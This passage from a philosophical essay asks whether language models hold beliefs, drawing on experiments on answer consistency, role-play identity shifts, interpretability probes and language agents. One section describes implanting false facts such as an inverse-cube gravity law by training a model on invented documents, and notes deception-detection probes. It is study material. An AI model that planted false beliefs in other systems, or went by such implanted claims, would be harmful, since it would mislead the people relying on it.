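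Smolin and Wilder assumed that some number *z* between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 of a model's answers about a case. For each decision *j*, they estimated two constants, *α* and *β*, such that

logit Pr(yes) = *αⱼ* + *βⱼ* logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*) and *βⱼ* is positive. A higher *z* always makes a yes more likely, but the formula allows for random variation and lets each prompt have its own threshold. They then inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

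For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often they ranked cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Predictions for the best models remained accurate on a kind of decision, or an area, not used to fit the formula. In these models, the answer to a single question about probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of *z*. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined for it.

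These results are better evidence of belief than any single affirmation. If a system had learned separate verbal habits for discussing probabilities and bets, there would be no reason to expect its answers about the two to agree. The experiment comes close to Stalnaker's account of belief because it tests for a state that combines with different goals to produce different decisions.

But each prompt repeated the details of the case, so the model could have worked out its answer from scratch each time without storing anything between prompts. The decisions were also only text, and no patient had a test because of them. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. Their number *z* measures how confident a model is about a question, but not how it represents the things in the question. Testing that would also require changing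 the names, for example by referring to the same Werewolf player by name in one prompt and by seat at the table in another.

### Facts implanted on purpose

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model false information and checked how far its effects spread. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and used 24 false facts, which ranged from unremarkable news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F).

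They compared three ways to implant a fact: stating it persuasively in the prompt, altering the parts of the model associated with it, and training the model on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presupposed the fact. They mixed these documents with the same number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers tested whether the model used the information by giving it tasks that did not mention that information, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether it kept to the information under pressure by telling it that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against it over four turns of conversation.

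A persuasive prompt made the model use the false fact in its work, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Altering parts of the model worked badly throughout. Training on documents had the most lasting effect, and models trained this way sometimes tried to persuade their opponent instead of abandoning the fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a mixed method that trains a model on documents linked to facts stated in its prompt. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the model still gave up the implanted belief when challenged repeatedly.

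The translation test cannot distinguish a model given a persuasive prompt from a model trained on the documents. Both will output "Bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F", so the test will accept a report that either model believes this. We have to look at the code each model writes for an oven and how each responds to arguments to see that the trained model holds the information more firmly.

The trained model is not always a clear case either. One that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a passage. Stalnaker might say that the model has two compartments, as a person can. Saying simply that the model believes the law, or that it doesn't, would be misleading. The researchers used another model to judge which answers fitted the false fact and left out those it classed as ambiguous, so borderline behaviour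 may be more common than their results suggest.

### Role-play

An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" is not stating a belief. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues suggest thinking of everything a chatbot outputs in this way. They distinguish the simulator, which is the language model plus the process that picks its words, from the characters it can produce, such as the helpful assistant or a villain in a story.

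If Shanahan and his colleagues are right, it is unclear whose beliefs the translation test would be testing. An actor can stop acting and tell us what he believes, but a chatbot that stops playing one character only starts playing another. Perhaps the beliefs belong to the characters. Shanahan and his colleagues concede that once a character can send emails and affect the world, it matters less whether it acts for itself or only plays the part of something that does.

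Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models respond differently to different roles. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which it was a secret agent questioned by the President about a security breach. Its reply included stage directions about its posture and expression, which suggests that it treated the scene as fiction. When they told it that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. But when they gave it instructions stating that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the plain instruction seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself.

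On this interpretation, "Gemini believes that it is Qwen" is true in a conversation with the instruction and false in one without it. People also change their minds when they hear something new, but Gemini's change doesn't carry over to a new conversation. So we have to decide whether to ascribe the belief to the weights, which are the same in both conversations, or to the model in a particular conversation.

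Smolin and Wilder studied this in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about the same case several separate times, and asked it for a probability many times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Evidence from one conversation helped predict answers in another, but evidence from the same conversation usually helped more. Some beliefs therefore seem to depend mainly on the weights, and others on the text the model has just written.

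Role-play also makes it harder to identify what a model wants. We can usually guess what a dog wants, such as food or safety, and then work out what it believes from its actions. Smith and colleagues note that nobody knows what desires, if any, to ascribe to a language model. When a tester is unsure of both the model's beliefs and its desires, many combinations of the two will fit the same output.

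### Reading beliefs from the inside

If a model's words may be part of a performance, we might look inside it instead. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes interpreting a system's internal mechanisms in terms of beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a continuous record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

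Researchers can already find some internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts, but Chalmers argues that these are not enough to show what a system believes. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might represent *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. Once we know which proposition it represents, we still need to know whether the system believes it, has it as a goal or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

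He distinguishes lasting beliefs from thoughts that are active at a particular time. In a language model, the lasting beliefs would be in the weights and the active thoughts in the activations, the temporary values the model computes as it processes a text. This distinction may help with the question of Gemini's identity, since the information that it is Gemini could remain in the weights while the activations represent it as Qwen.

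Chalmers also wants to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. He allows "generalized" attitudes, which include maps and other representations that are not built like sentences. In this broad sense, even a thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. This makes the research easier to start, but we could not tell from a log of generalized attitudes whether any of them were beliefs in the ordinary sense.

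Slocum and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish a model's activations for true statements from those for false ones. When a fact came only from a prompt, the activations differed from those for facts the model had learned in the usual way, but when it came from the invented documents, they were usually similar, unless the false fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The probe results therefore agreed fairly well with how the models behaved under challenge, and together the two results are more convincing than either would be alone.

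A probe cannot show what a model believes on its own, because someone has to train it on labelled examples. If the labels come from what is true, the probe may detect what most texts assert, whether or not the model accepts it. If they come from the model's answers, we again have to judge whether those answers are sincere. Smith and colleagues describe this difficulty for probes meant to detect deception. Researchers cannot check such a probe without examples they are confident are deceptive, and to label those they already need to know what the model believes.

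Someone who explains belief by its role in action may also doubt that every belief has its own internal pattern. A chess program may regularly play a certain kind of attack, and its opponent may rely on this, even though the program has no separate representation of such attacks and finds each one through general search. Smith and colleagues think a language model's beliefs could be like this.

A thought log would not remove the problem of substitution either. Someone who writes "The model believes that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*" in the log has chosen "George Eliot" over "Mary Ann Evans". To justify the choice, they would have to find out whether the model's activations are similar for the two names. This is a substitution test on internal states, and research on how models represent the same thing in different languages has begun to do something similar.

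### Language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, think that some existing systems have beliefs. Their best candidates are language agents rather than simple chatbots. A language agent combines a language model with files of observations, goals and plans. Joon Park and colleagues built such agents in 2023 and placed them in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records its observations in English sentences. A language model then selects the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and plans the agent's day.

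One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the town's other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent meets Stalnaker's definitions, because it is disposed to act in ways that would bring about a successful party if its records of the town were accurate. They think it also qualifies on the views of Davidson and Dennett, because its many conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party.

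They identify the agent's belief that *p* with its having a sentence in its memory that states that *p*. This looks like Fodor's language of thought, except that the sentences are in plain English and anyone can read them. A report of the agent's belief can translate or copy a sentence that guides what the agent does, even if the agent never outputs that sentence in conversation. Such a sentence is much better evidence of belief than a chatbot's affirming that *p*. But a sentence in a file does nothing until the language model uses it, so the file can't explain how the system understands the sentence. Dennett would call this a loan of intelligence until someone explains how the language model uses the sentence.

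The philosopher Christian List reaches a similar conclusion with a more general argument. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he proposes that we should count an AI system as an intentional agent if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as one. Being made of mindless parts does not rule this out, because human beings are made of mindless cells.

Others would require more before saying that these agents have beliefs. Shanahan's cautions apply less to an agent that can observe and act, but Smallville is a world of text descriptions, and its residents still can't look at a real pot. On Eric Schwitzgebel's view, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain it, having a belief involves dispositions to have conscious experiences as well as dispositions to act and reason. An agent with only the dispositions to act and reason would be a borderline case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that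 most theories of belief have no such requirement, and that we could know that intelligent aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over what these models can do to long-standing disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Schwitzgebel's requirement illustrates this, since someone who accepts it could read every sentence in an agent's memory, watch the agent act on them, and still not know whether it fully believed any of them.
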